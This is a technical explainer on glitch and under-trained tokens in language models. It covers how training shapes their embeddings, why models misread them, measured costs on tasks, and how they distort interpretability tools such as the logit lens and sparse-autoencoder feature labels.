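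With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the unseen token's vector by 0.99997, so its length halves about every 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps its length is about 5% of the original, and after 500,000 it is about 3 ten-millionths.

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, the vector keeps 22% of its length. Over 500,000 steps, it keeps 0.06%. Some training code applies the decay independently of the learning rate. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses this form with a decay rate of 0.0001, which would shrink an unused input vector to less than 0.005% of its length in 100,000 steps.

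Some models do not show this pattern. Land and Bartolo found that the code behind GPT-NeoX and Pythia applies decay only to weights that the model uses in the current step. Untrained input vectors in these models therefore stay at their starting values, which are low but not zero. The first version of OLMo had no decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to examine its output vectors instead. OLMo v1.7 applies decay to the embeddings, and its untrained input vectors are close to zero.

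Decay also affects tokens that are rare but not absent. In the first example above, the input vector of a token that occurs once every 23,000 steps would shrink to half its length between occurrences. Land and Bartolo suggest that the choice of decay may affect how well models learn rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic comparison in recent language models.

A token can also have a well-trained input vector but an output vector that training only pushes away. That is probably why Jamba almost never produces its start-of-text marker.

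With tied embeddings, the same vector represents a token in the input and scores it as a possible output. If a token never appears in training, its vector gets no updates from the input side, but every prediction still pushes it from the output side, so weight decay does not bring it to zero. The vector stops growing when the push and the decay balance. With a decay rate of 0.1, a push that averages 1% of a full Adam step holds a coordinate at 0.1. If a vector has 768 such coordinates, as many as GPT-2 small uses, its length is about 2.8.

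### Near the centre, near zero or unusually long

These two mechanisms help reconcile observations that seem to conflict. Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed glitch tokens because the tokens lay close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. In a follow-up post, they measured the distances in three models that share GPT-2's vocabulary and found the opposite pattern in one of them.

| Model | Embeddings | Example | Its distance from the centroid | Average distance |
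|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Separate | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small | Tied | " TheNitrome" | 1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | " TheNitrome" | 3.32 | 1.84 |

In GPT-2 XL, the tokens nearest the centroid are ordinary ones such as " It" and " That", and glitch tokens are among the farthest away.

The GPT-J result is what weight decay would produce in a separate input matrix. Vectors that shrink almost to zero all end up at nearly the same distance from the centroid, which is the centroid's distance from the origin. The nearest tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins list for GPT-J all lie between 0.062 and 0.064 from the centroid. They suggested that glitch tokens' embeddings might have stayed close to their starting values. That could happen in a separate input matrix without decay, but not in GPT-2, whose tied vectors change with every prediction during training.

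Their position near the centroid also explains why these tokens kept turning up in the researchers' clusters. If two ordinary GPT-J vectors are each 1.00 from the centroid in unrelated directions, they are about 1.41 apart. A token at the centroid is only 1.00 from each of them, so it is closer to most tokens than they are to one another.

In GPT-2 small, the vector for " TheNitrome" is closer to the centroid than most tokens' vectors are, though not at it. A vector near the centroid can still be long if the centroid is far from the origin. In the models of the same size that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with standard Adam, the centroid's distance from the origin was 67–82% of the average vector length. Suppose the centroid is 3 units from the origin and training has pushed an untrained token's vector to a point 4 units from the origin in the same direction. An ordinary token's vector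 lies 2 units from the centroid, at right angles to that direction. The untrained token is then only 1 unit from the centroid, but its vector is 4 units long, compared with about 3.6 for the ordinary token. This would fit with the unusually long output vectors that researchers have reported for many glitch tokens in GPT-2 small.

If the push had moved the untrained token 7 units from the origin, the token would be 4 units from the centroid and one of the tokens farthest from it, as in GPT-2 XL. The same mechanism can therefore produce both patterns. Which one a model has depends on how far the push moves untrained vectors compared with how widely the other vectors spread, and the published distances do not explain why GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL differ.

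Some glitch tokens in GPT-2 small are also far from the centroid. "inventoryQuantity", at a distance of 5.23, and "natureconservancy", at 5.12, are both among the 20 farthest tokens. Both come from repetitive commercial or institutional web pages, and they may have appeared in training often enough for a few very similar contexts to pull their vectors strongly in one direction. If so, they are glitch tokens that were trained, and the derivations above do not apply to them.

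The table below summarizes what each design does to the vectors of an untrained token.

| Vector | Weight decay | What changes the vector | Result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input | On every row | Decay only | Close to zero | OLMo v1.7, probably GPT-J |
| Separate input | Only on rows in use | Nothing | Stays at its starting value | GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| Separate input | None | Nothing | Stays at its starting value | OLMo v1 |
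| Separate output | With or without | A push at every prediction, and any decay | Shares a direction with other untrained tokens | All of the models above |
| Tied | With or without | A push at every prediction, and any decay | Shares a direction, often long; near the centroid or far from it | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL |

A short vector is therefore a sign of poor training only in some model designs. In a model with tied embeddings trained with Adam, a rare token is more likely to have a long vector.

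### Can a token's position make it impossible to predict?

The centroid finding suggests a geometric reason why models fail to produce glitch tokens. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved that a model cannot make a token its top prediction if the token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

The proof takes one line. Suppose that token $k$'s output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, so that $u_k = \sum_i a_i u_i$, where no weight $a_i$ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For any hidden state $h$,

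$$z_k = u_k \cdot h = \sum_i a_i\,(u_i \cdot h) = \sum_i a_i z_i \le \max_i z_i$$

If a token's output vector is an average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same average of their logits, so at least one of those tokens has a logit at least as high. For example, (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). With the hidden state (3, 1), the logits for (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) are 4, 6 and 2. With the hidden state (1, 1), all three logits are 2, so the middle token ties for the highest, but no hidden state can give it a higher logit than both of the others.

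This limits the token's probability to 50%, because another token is always at least as likely. A model that always picks the most likely token would never output this one, except perhaps in a tie, but a model that samples at random could. Some models, including GPT-J and Phi-2, also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's logit. For these models, the proof works only if token $k$'s bias is no higher than the same weighted average of the other tokens' biases.

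Demeter and colleagues found evidence of the effect in small recurrent language models. For each word, they took the highest probability the model gave it in the training text. In their weakest model, whose vectors had 50 dimensions, the 500 highest of these values averaged 0.004% for words inside the hull and 44.3% for words outside it. In a stronger model with 200 dimensions, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%. They could identify interior words only approximately, because computing an exact hull takes too long in so many dimensions.

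The effect fades as the number of dimensions grows, because the hull then has room for many more corners. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) reports a calculation that, among 10,000 tokens with random vectors, one would expect every token to be possible to predict once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 dimensions.

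They also developed an exact test for real models. For each token, the test searches for a hidden state that would make that token the top prediction. It first tries the token's own output vector. If another token scores higher, the test reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two tokens tie, then checks again. If 2,500 attempts fail, a slower method either finds a suitable hidden state or proves that none exists.

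Grivas and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and found that every token could be the top prediction. The search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average in the models they name, so the first guess usually worked. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same test to two more transformer language models and also found that every token could be the top prediction.

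Grivas and colleagues found impossible tokens in 13 of 143 translation models. Most were single characters or garbled text. One was "erecti", a fragment that the tokenizer produced only from misspellings and rare clinical words. In general, rare tokens were the hardest to prove possible.

The convex hull therefore explains little about why GPT-2 cannot repeat its glitch tokens. The argument also concerns only output vectors, so it probably does not apply to GPT-J's near-zero vectors, which seem to come from the input matrix. A better explanation is that some hidden state would make the token the top prediction, but the model never learned to produce that state because training never rewarded it. The component that ordinary hidden states share also lowers the logits of all untrained tokens.

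### Centering the output embeddings during training

Recent work on the shift of the whole vocabulary aims instead to keep training stable. Very large logits suffer from rounding errors, which the softmax magnifies. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 14.2%, but if the computer rounds its logit to 128, the probability falls to 9.1%. Errors like this can cause an expensive training run to fail.

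Their remedy is to keep the average output embedding, $\mu$, at the origin. The average logit equals $\mu \cdot h$, so an average vector far from the origin can shift every logit by a large amount. One version, μ-centering, subtracts $\mu$ from every output embedding after each training step. This shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. The other version, μ-loss, adds a small penalty for the squared length of $\mu$.

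Stollenwerk and colleagues tested both on models with 16 million to 221 million parameters, at seven learning rates. They scored each method by how much the loss rose on average at learning rates other than the best one. The scores below are for models with separate matrices.

| Method | Score across five model sizes (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.306–0.508 |
| Weight decay on the output embeddings | 0.102–0.381 |
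| z-loss, a penalty on the softmax denominator | 0.033–0.235 |
| Soft-capping, a smooth limit on each logit | 0.024–0.073 |
| μ-loss | 0.027–0.056 |
| μ-centering | 0.028–0.061 |

Centering was more stable than z-loss, the most common remedy, and about as good as soft-capping, which Google used in Gemma 2. The models were small, so the case for centering in large models depends on earlier evidence that this kind of test predicts stability at scale.

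None of this helps an untrained token. Subtracting the same vector from every output embedding leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the token keeps its low probability and the next prediction pushes its embedding just as before. The z-loss does not help either, because a very negative logit adds almost nothing to the softmax denominator, and the penalty hardly changes as the logit falls further.

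Centering changes the length of an untrained token's vector, because the new length is the old distance from the centroid. Centering the finished embeddings of GPT-2 small would leave " TheNitrome" with a vector less than half the average length. In GPT-2 XL, the same token's vector would be almost twice the average length.

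## What goes wrong when a model reads such a token?

A model that reads a glitch token usually answers fluently, as if the prompt had contained different text, and seldom gives any sign that something is wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, describe a question about the game studio Nitrome that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered correctly. When they deleted one space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome" and the model wrote about curry dishes instead. That answer is obviously wrong, but the "fortawesome" error that Tang and colleagues report is harder to notice because a fort-building game could plausibly have that name.

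### Five kinds of wrong answer

Li and colleagues tested seven models with three tokenizers, whose vocabularies have 182,517 entries in total. They asked the models to repeat entries, spell them and count their characters. They collected 7,895 entries that caused failures. Three of the researchers then sorted the wrong answers into five groups. The table gives the range of each group's share across the seven models.

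| Symptom | Example | Share of repetition failures | Share of spelling failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Llama 2 13B repeats "wurden" as "werden" | 2–27% | 26–47% |
| Refusal | GPT-4 declines to repeat an offensive word | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| Unrelated answer | GPT-4 repeats "NoArgsConstructor" as "NoSuchElementException" | 1–16% | 3–18% |
| Repeating the question | GPT-3.5 answers "BundleOrNil" with "Of course! Here is the repeated string:" | 16–28% | 18–35% |
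| Random characters | GPT-4 repeats "]!=" as "]=!=" | 30–80% | 8–47% |

These shares depend on the tokens as much as on the models. The random-characters group covers tokens that contain no letters, so it is large when many failing tokens are punctuation. GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word probably comes from its safety training rather than a failure to read the token. Li and colleagues classed every wrong character count as an unrelated answer. For example, text-davinci-003 counted four characters in "Smartstocks", which has eleven.

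Some of the failing tokens are ordinary words. Llama 2 copied "wurden" badly even though it had probably seen the word often, since "wurden" and "werden" are both common German verb forms. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", perhaps because the prompt asked for hyphens between the letters.

Models misread the username " davidjl" in different ways. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" in June 2023. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5, which has the same vocabulary, repeated it as "justice". All four answers begin with J, and two contain the J, D and L of the original. The models seem to have learned a little about the token's spelling, but not enough to reproduce it.

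Glitch tokens can also make replies longer. When Li and colleagues set no length limit, replies averaged 199 tokens for glitch tokens and 59 for normal tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked to repeat about 70,000 vocabulary entries, twice each. With some prompts, "talagsaon", a word from a Philippine language, produced an endless run of blank characters. DeepSeek can also repeat itself endlessly without any glitch token, so a loop is weak evidence of a faulty vocabulary entry.

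Some glitch tokens can also make a model stop reasoning too soon. DeepSeek's r1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a special marker separates the two parts. The model sometimes read " Nameeee" and several other glitch tokens as this marker, so it broke off its reasoning and its output became confused.

### Why the model cannot copy the token

Repeating a string should be easy even if the model has no idea what it means. The model uses attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, to carry the token's vector to the place where the answer begins. In a simplified version, a matrix $W$ transforms the token's input embedding $e_a$ on the way. The correct token $a$ then beats another token $b$ by

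$$z_a - z_b = (u_a - u_b)\cdot W e_a$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output embeddings. This difference can become too small in two ways, and they match the two kinds of damage that training does to untrained vectors.

If weight decay has shrunk the input embedding $e_a$ almost to zero, the logit difference is close to zero for every competing token. Suppose an ordinary token has a logit 10 higher than a competitor's, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely. If its input embedding shrinks to 5% of its length and nothing else changes, the gap falls to 0.5, and the token is only about 1.6 times as likely. Any word that fits the rest of the prompt slightly better will then be more likely.

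If instead training has pushed all the untrained output embeddings in the same direction, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are nearly equal whenever both tokens are untrained. The model then gives all untrained tokens nearly the same probability when it writes, and the same push makes that probability low.

Unlike the formula, most real models rescale each vector before a layer processes it, which can restore the length of a shrunken embedding. But the embedding still points in its original random direction, and the layers never learned to use that direction. The unscaled embedding also stays tiny compared with what the layers add to it.

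If the vector doesn't identify the token, the model has to rely on context, and some of DeepSeek's errors fit this. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes entries such as "referentziak" and "Kapunoang" as blank slates. The model read them as a random word that suited the sentence, as nothing, or as a copy of the previous word. " Nameeee" behaved similarly in some prompts. When asked "Who is John Nameeee?", the model wrote about John McCain or John the Baptist, and it turned "Nameeee plus Nameeee" into "one plus one".

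When a user typed the marker for the end of the reasoning, r1 treated it as if it had no meaning of its own, but V3, which does not write out its reasoning first, read it correctly. The author had V3 discuss the marker and then let r1 continue the conversation. With V3's reply in the context, r1 identified the marker, but it then kept trying to end reasoning that it had already ended, and replied to itself in a loop.

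An empty vector cannot explain every failure. ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", but a guess from context should vary with the prompt. Some vectors seem to encode a topic but not a specific word. "Kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and DeepSeek often read it as "temperature" or "°C". The author suggests that Cebuano Wikipedia uses the word mostly to describe climate. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins's first post, noticed that ChatGPT sometimes read usernames from the Reddit counting forum as numbers. These tokens probably occurred in training, but in such similar contexts that the models learned only what usually surrounds them.

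Word fragments, such as "bsite" in ChatGPT, are a milder case. DeepSeek repeated "VERTISEMENT" as "ADVERTISEMENT" and "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY", so it had clearly learned which words these fragments belong to.

### What differs inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's internal activity differs between glitch and normal tokens. They asked Llama 2 7B to repeat each of the 32,000 entries in its vocabulary, and it failed on 6,425. They then chose 6,425 normal tokens at random and used the same kind of request for every token. Just before the model began its answer, they recorded its attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes at the current position. They also recorded activations in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one position at a time.

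In some attention heads, each of which computes one set of attention weights, the weights were mostly low and smoothly distributed for normal tokens but irregular for glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues projected the MLP activations from thousands of dimensions onto two, where normal tokens formed a dense cluster and glitch tokens were widely scattered.

Two other models showed similar contrasts. In the example from Qwen 7B, the attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and mostly between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral 7B, the weights clustered around 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

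Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap at each layer using the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one distribution has to move to match another. In Llama 2, the gap was largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32. They concluded that a small disturbance in the early layers grows as it passes through the model.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. The late layers prepare the next word, so activity there would differ whenever a model is about to give a wrong answer, whatever the cause. Some of the contrast may also come from the text itself, if the fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary that failed the test has more punctuation and foreign-language fragments than the rest. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that the activity matters. They repaired about half the failures in five models by changing MLP activations in selected late layers.

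### The cost in ordinary tasks

Few users ask a model to repeat a single token, so Tang and colleagues also tested glitch tokens in three more realistic tasks. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. For each token, the model had to answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy a sentence that contains it, and complete code that uses it as a variable or function name.

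| Model | Questions | Copying | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 45.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.8% | 39.5% | 54.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 45.8% | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9% | 36.7% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.4% | 33.3% | 45.6% |

Average accuracy was 45.2%, and 70.7% of the tokens caused a failure on at least one task. These figures imply that the tokens that caused any failure did so on about 2.3 of the three tasks on average, so the errors were concentrated in certain tokens. Many of the 29.3% that caused no failure may be tokens whose only effect is to make a model miscount letters. Such tokens make up 15–29% of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found in each model.

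The tasks are not easy, and Tang and colleagues give no scores for normal tokens, so the glitch tokens may not have caused every error. Their experiment with a different tokenization of the same text is a fairer comparison. Average accuracy rose to 67.8%, so the original tokenization accounted for at least 22.6 percentage points of the error rate. The new tokenization also reduced the models' loss on the 32 tokens after the string by 3.8% on average, so a glitch token also makes the following text slightly harder to predict.

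These figures apply only when a prompt contains a glitch token and the answer depends on it. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, only 1.9% of items contained a glitch token. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had the highest share, at 7.6%. Changing the tokenization altered the result on just 7 of 489 affected items, making 5 correct and 2 wrong. The problem therefore barely shows up in benchmark scores, and most users would rarely notice it.

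Li and colleagues found a much higher frequency. In three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, glitch tokens made up 2.1–3.4% of all tokens, averaged over their seven models. At 2%, nearly two thirds of 50-token questions would contain at least one. Their estimate is higher partly because their lists include common entries. For Vicuna 13B, a model derived from Llama, one of them is "doesn", presumably from "doesn't". A model may misspell "doesn" in a test and still understand "doesn't" in a sentence, so the count overstates how often glitch tokens do harm.

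### Half-characters in unfamiliar pairs

A model can also fail on text even when it has learned each of the tokens well. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies tokens that begin or end in the middle of a character. Its example is "ट能", a letter used in Hindi followed by a Chinese character. The letter takes three bytes. One token holds the first two, and the next holds the third and the whole Chinese character.

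The first two bytes could begin any of 64 characters, so the model can identify the letter only by combining the two tokens. It rarely has to do this in training, because Hindi letters hardly ever appear directly before Chinese characters. When Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 what the phrase meant, its reply was about an unreadable symbol followed by the Korean syllable 능.

To rule out under-training, they used only the half of each vocabulary whose embeddings looked best trained according to Land and Bartolo's measures. From these tokens they made as many as 100 pairs per model, each mixing two writing systems. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it with any of four prompts. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens that looked about equally well trained. They also gave the models the original text again, but split between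 characters.

| Model | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Original text split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the better control, because the complete-token pairs contain different text that may be less strange. With the new split, failures fell by between 35% and 98% in four of the five models and rose slightly in Command R, even though the split should make the task harder, since the tokenizer never produces it and the model has more tokens to reproduce. Jang and colleagues suggest that Command R's vocabulary, about twice as large as most of the others, may have affected how well it learned its tokens, but they did not test this.

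These failures resemble those of glitch tokens, but the pair causes them rather than either entry alone. A search that tests one vocabulary entry at a time would miss them, and the pairs far outnumber the incomplete tokens that form them. The 1,224 incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary can form about 71,000 valid pairs, and the 2,956 in Command R's can form almost 1.5 million. Most of those pairs probably never occur in ordinary text.

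### The Claude Opus 5 case

Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a LessWrong post, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the post describes a different fault. When a user typed "see the below", followed by a long dash on its own line, Claude replied with text that looked like someone else's prompt. The post's author concluded that Claude was continuing the user's message as if it were unfinished, having first suspected that it was leaking other users' messages. A request to see "the math proof below" produced a proof. When the author asked where the text had come from, Claude consistently attributed it to the user.

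Readers had mixed success reproducing this. One saw it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through the API. Others could no longer reproduce it on the website, and one concluded that Anthropic had fixed it there. One commenter called it a problem with "role perception", meaning that the model loses track of whose turn it is.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a closely related behaviour, measured in July 2026 with more than 1,300 requests. A message containing only three dashes, two hash signs, three underscores or a row of ten dashes often made Claude write a whole story or technical document. All of these are formatting marks in Markdown, a simple notation for structuring text. When the message was two dashes, which have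 no such function, Claude correctly replied that it looked empty. A single damaged vocabulary entry would not explain why several different strings have the same effect.

Claude also read the input correctly. The blogger sent the start of a file header that broke off after "layout: post", and some replies began with "_id" or "_title", which complete the names "post_id" and "post_title". A model that had misread "post" would be unlikely to continue it this way.

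The most effective remedy was to describe the situation to Claude. Without any instructions, Claude answered three dashes with a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. When the blogger added a line telling it that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it asked for clarification in all 24 attempts. With the line "You are a helpful assistant", which does not mention a conversation, it still produced a document in 9 of 12 attempts.

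## How do under-trained tokens distort readings of a model's features?

An under-trained token can mislead researchers even when it never appears in the text they study. Vocabulary projection multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives every vocabulary entry a score, including the under-trained ones.

### From the logit lens to feature labels

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist took the vectors that GPT-2 passes from layer to layer and converted each one into token scores, which the model itself does only after its last layer. This "logit lens" showed how a prediction forms. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". Nostalgebraist suggested that the lens works because each layer adds a change to its input, which tends to keep vectors from different layers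 in the same coordinate system, but warned that it shows only part of what is going on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other open models.

Researchers also apply vocabulary projection to fixed parts of a model. A neuron in an MLP has an output vector, which it adds to the hidden state when it is active. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits activations into many features, of which few are active at once. If $d$ is the direction of a feature or neuron, the score of token $i$ is

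$$s_i = u_i \cdot d$$

where $u_i$ is the token's output embedding. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, calculates this score for every token. As *SCOPE* (2025) describes, the site then lists the tokens with the highest scores, which the feature promotes, and those with the lowest, which it suppresses. A person or a language model can name the feature from these lists, usually together with texts that activate it.

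*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) still uses this method, looking for traces of hidden behaviours by counting relevant words among the 100 most promoted tokens. In a test about German cities, 12 of the 100 were relevant, including "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH" (a German type of company). Because the list has a fixed length, each irrelevant token takes a place that a relevant one might have filled.

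### What the scores usually look like

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) examined the scores across the whole vocabulary for SAE features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For most features, the scores formed a rough bell curve with some outliers, which were often related words. For example, one feature's highest-scoring tokens had to do with statistics. Its lowest-scoring tokens had no clear theme, which was common.

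The distributions of other features had different shapes. Bloom and Lin described them using standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (which is high when a few values lie very far from the rest).

| Type of feature | Shape of the scores | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Narrow, with very high kurtosis | Promotes a few tokens, such as closing brackets |
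| Prediction | Long tail of high scores | Promotes a larger set, such as digits or verbs in one tense |
| Suppression | Long tail of low scores | Suppresses a set of tokens |
| Partition | Wide, often with two peaks | Separates the vocabulary by initial spaces and capital letters |

A short list of top tokens can mislead even if every vector is normal. Judging by its top tokens, one feature seemed to promote pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full distribution showed that it promoted many kinds of tokens in capitals. Another feature seemed to promote boys' names, but it also promoted titles such as "Mr" and often activated on punctuation after "he" or "his".

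Bloom and Lin's method, like Neuronpedia's lists, relies on outlier tokens to show what a feature does, but a token can also be an outlier because its output embedding is abnormal. Bloom and Lin do not discuss glitch tokens.

### Long vectors get large scores

The score depends on the lengths of both vectors as well as on the angle between them:

$$s_i = \lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

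Suppose a feature has length 1. An ordinary token whose output embedding has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the feature scores 0.30. An under-trained token with length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.12 scores 0.36, so it ranks higher even though it is much less aligned with the feature.

Chance alone can produce such cases. In a space of 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between unrelated vectors is typically around 0.036. A token of length 3 needs a similarity of 0.10 to match the ordinary token's score. If 500 tokens had this length and pointed in random directions, one or two would be expected to reach 0.10.

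The score of 0.36 is correct in one sense, because the model uses the same multiplication to calculate its logits. An active feature therefore raises the long token's logit more than the ordinary token's. But the increase hardly matters if other parts of the model keep the long token very unlikely. Adding 0.36 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million raises its probability to about 1.4 in a million, while adding 0.30 to the logit of a token with a probability of 5% raises it to about 6.6%. The feature changes the model's output much more through the second token, even though the list ranks the first one higher.

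The distortion depends on the model's design. In models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2 small, under-trained tokens often have long vectors. If a model's untrained output embeddings are shorter than average, the same formula gives those tokens small scores and keeps them out of the lists.

### Unused tokens can move together

Training pushes the output embeddings of untrained tokens in a shared direction, so a feature with even a small component along that direction raises or lowers the scores of all these tokens at once.

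For example, suppose 300 untrained tokens have vectors of length 3, each with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the shared direction. A feature of length 1 has a component of 0.1 along that direction. This component alone gives every untrained token a score of about

$$3 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 \approx 0.30$$

The remaining differences between the vectors typically change these scores by only about 0.015. All 300 tokens therefore score close to the ordinary token with a cosine similarity of 0.30, and more than a hundred would probably score higher than it, so they could fill the top-ten list. If the component were −0.1, the 300 tokens would be near the bottom of the ranking instead.

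In 768 dimensions, only about one random direction in 180 would have a component this large. The proportion could be higher among real features, because they are not random and the hidden states they come from share a component along the same line.

Near-equal scores are a sign of this effect. An undated dashboard by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shows an example in GPT-2. The example uses a direction from principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which activations vary most. For each word of a text, the dashboard lists the tokens whose logits this direction raises and lowers most. At one occurrence of the word "a", the five lowest contributions lie between −0.571 and −0.564, and the tokens include "RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload". At the name "Grayson", "RandomRedditor" is among the five highest instead. These tokens have no obvious connection with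 either word. Because the direction is not an SAE feature, the example is little evidence of how common the pattern is among SAE features.

A list full of unused tokens can also describe a feature accurately. *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency*, a LessWrong post, reports a direction that tracks how often tokens occur in the training data. A feature along that direction would separate rare tokens from common ones, so its list should contain unused tokens. Looking for a topic that "RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload" have in common would be a mistake.

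### Vectors close to zero show default tokens

A projection can also go wrong because of the vector that researchers project. In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to gradients, which show how training would change a model's weights. In one experiment, they calculated the change that would make GPT-2 medium complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris" instead of "Barcelona", then projected the changes to individual neurons in layer 14.

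Neurons with large changes gave clear results, with "Paris" at one end of the ranking. Neurons with the smallest changes all had a comma, "the" and "and" at the top. "VIDIA" and "advertisement" were at the bottom, sometimes with "Magikarp", a piece of " SolidGoldMagikarp". A vector of zeros produced nearly the same lists.

These default tokens come from the normalization that GPT-2 applies before it calculates the logits, which the logit lens includes. The normalization rescales a vector $x$ to a standard length and then adds a fixed vector:

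$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors $\gamma$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If $x$ is zero, only $b$ remains, and the list shows the tokens that $b$ favours. If $x$ is very short, $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$, so the rescaled vector is still shorter than the standard length and $b$ still dominates.

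The formula matches the results well. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 dimensions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001. The second column below gives the vector's length after the division as a share of the standard length, assuming its coordinates average zero.

| Original length | Length after division | Highest tokens | Lowest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | 99.7% | Paris, Paris, Marse | ufact, Logged, otomy |
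| 0.033 | 31% | ufact, Gerr, sheriff | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| 0.001 | 1% | a comma, the, and | VIDIA, advertisement, Magikarp |
| 0 | 0% | a comma, the, and | VIDIA, advertisement, Companies |

Training subtracts gradients from the weights, so Katz and colleagues looked for the new answer among the lowest-ranked tokens, where "Magikarp" appeared. They attributed the unclear tokens in their figures, such as "VIDIA", to vectors with almost no length.

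SAE features usually avoid this distortion. If researchers multiply a feature directly by the unembedding matrix, its length scales all the scores equally, so their order stays the same. Even if they apply the normalization first, a feature of length 1 in GPT-2 small reaches more than 99% of the standard length. The problem mainly affects gradients and other vectors that can be tiny. In models whose normalization adds no fixed vector, such as Llama 2, a zero vector gives every token the same score, so any ranking is arbitrary.

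### A few outliers can look like a clean concept

Nobody can read the token lists of millions of features, so researchers also use summary statistics. Kurtosis is attractive because a feature that strongly affects a few related tokens and hardly any others should have a high value. For scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess kurtosis is the average of

$$\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

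minus 3, so that a normal distribution has a value of zero. The fourth power gives extreme values enormous weight.

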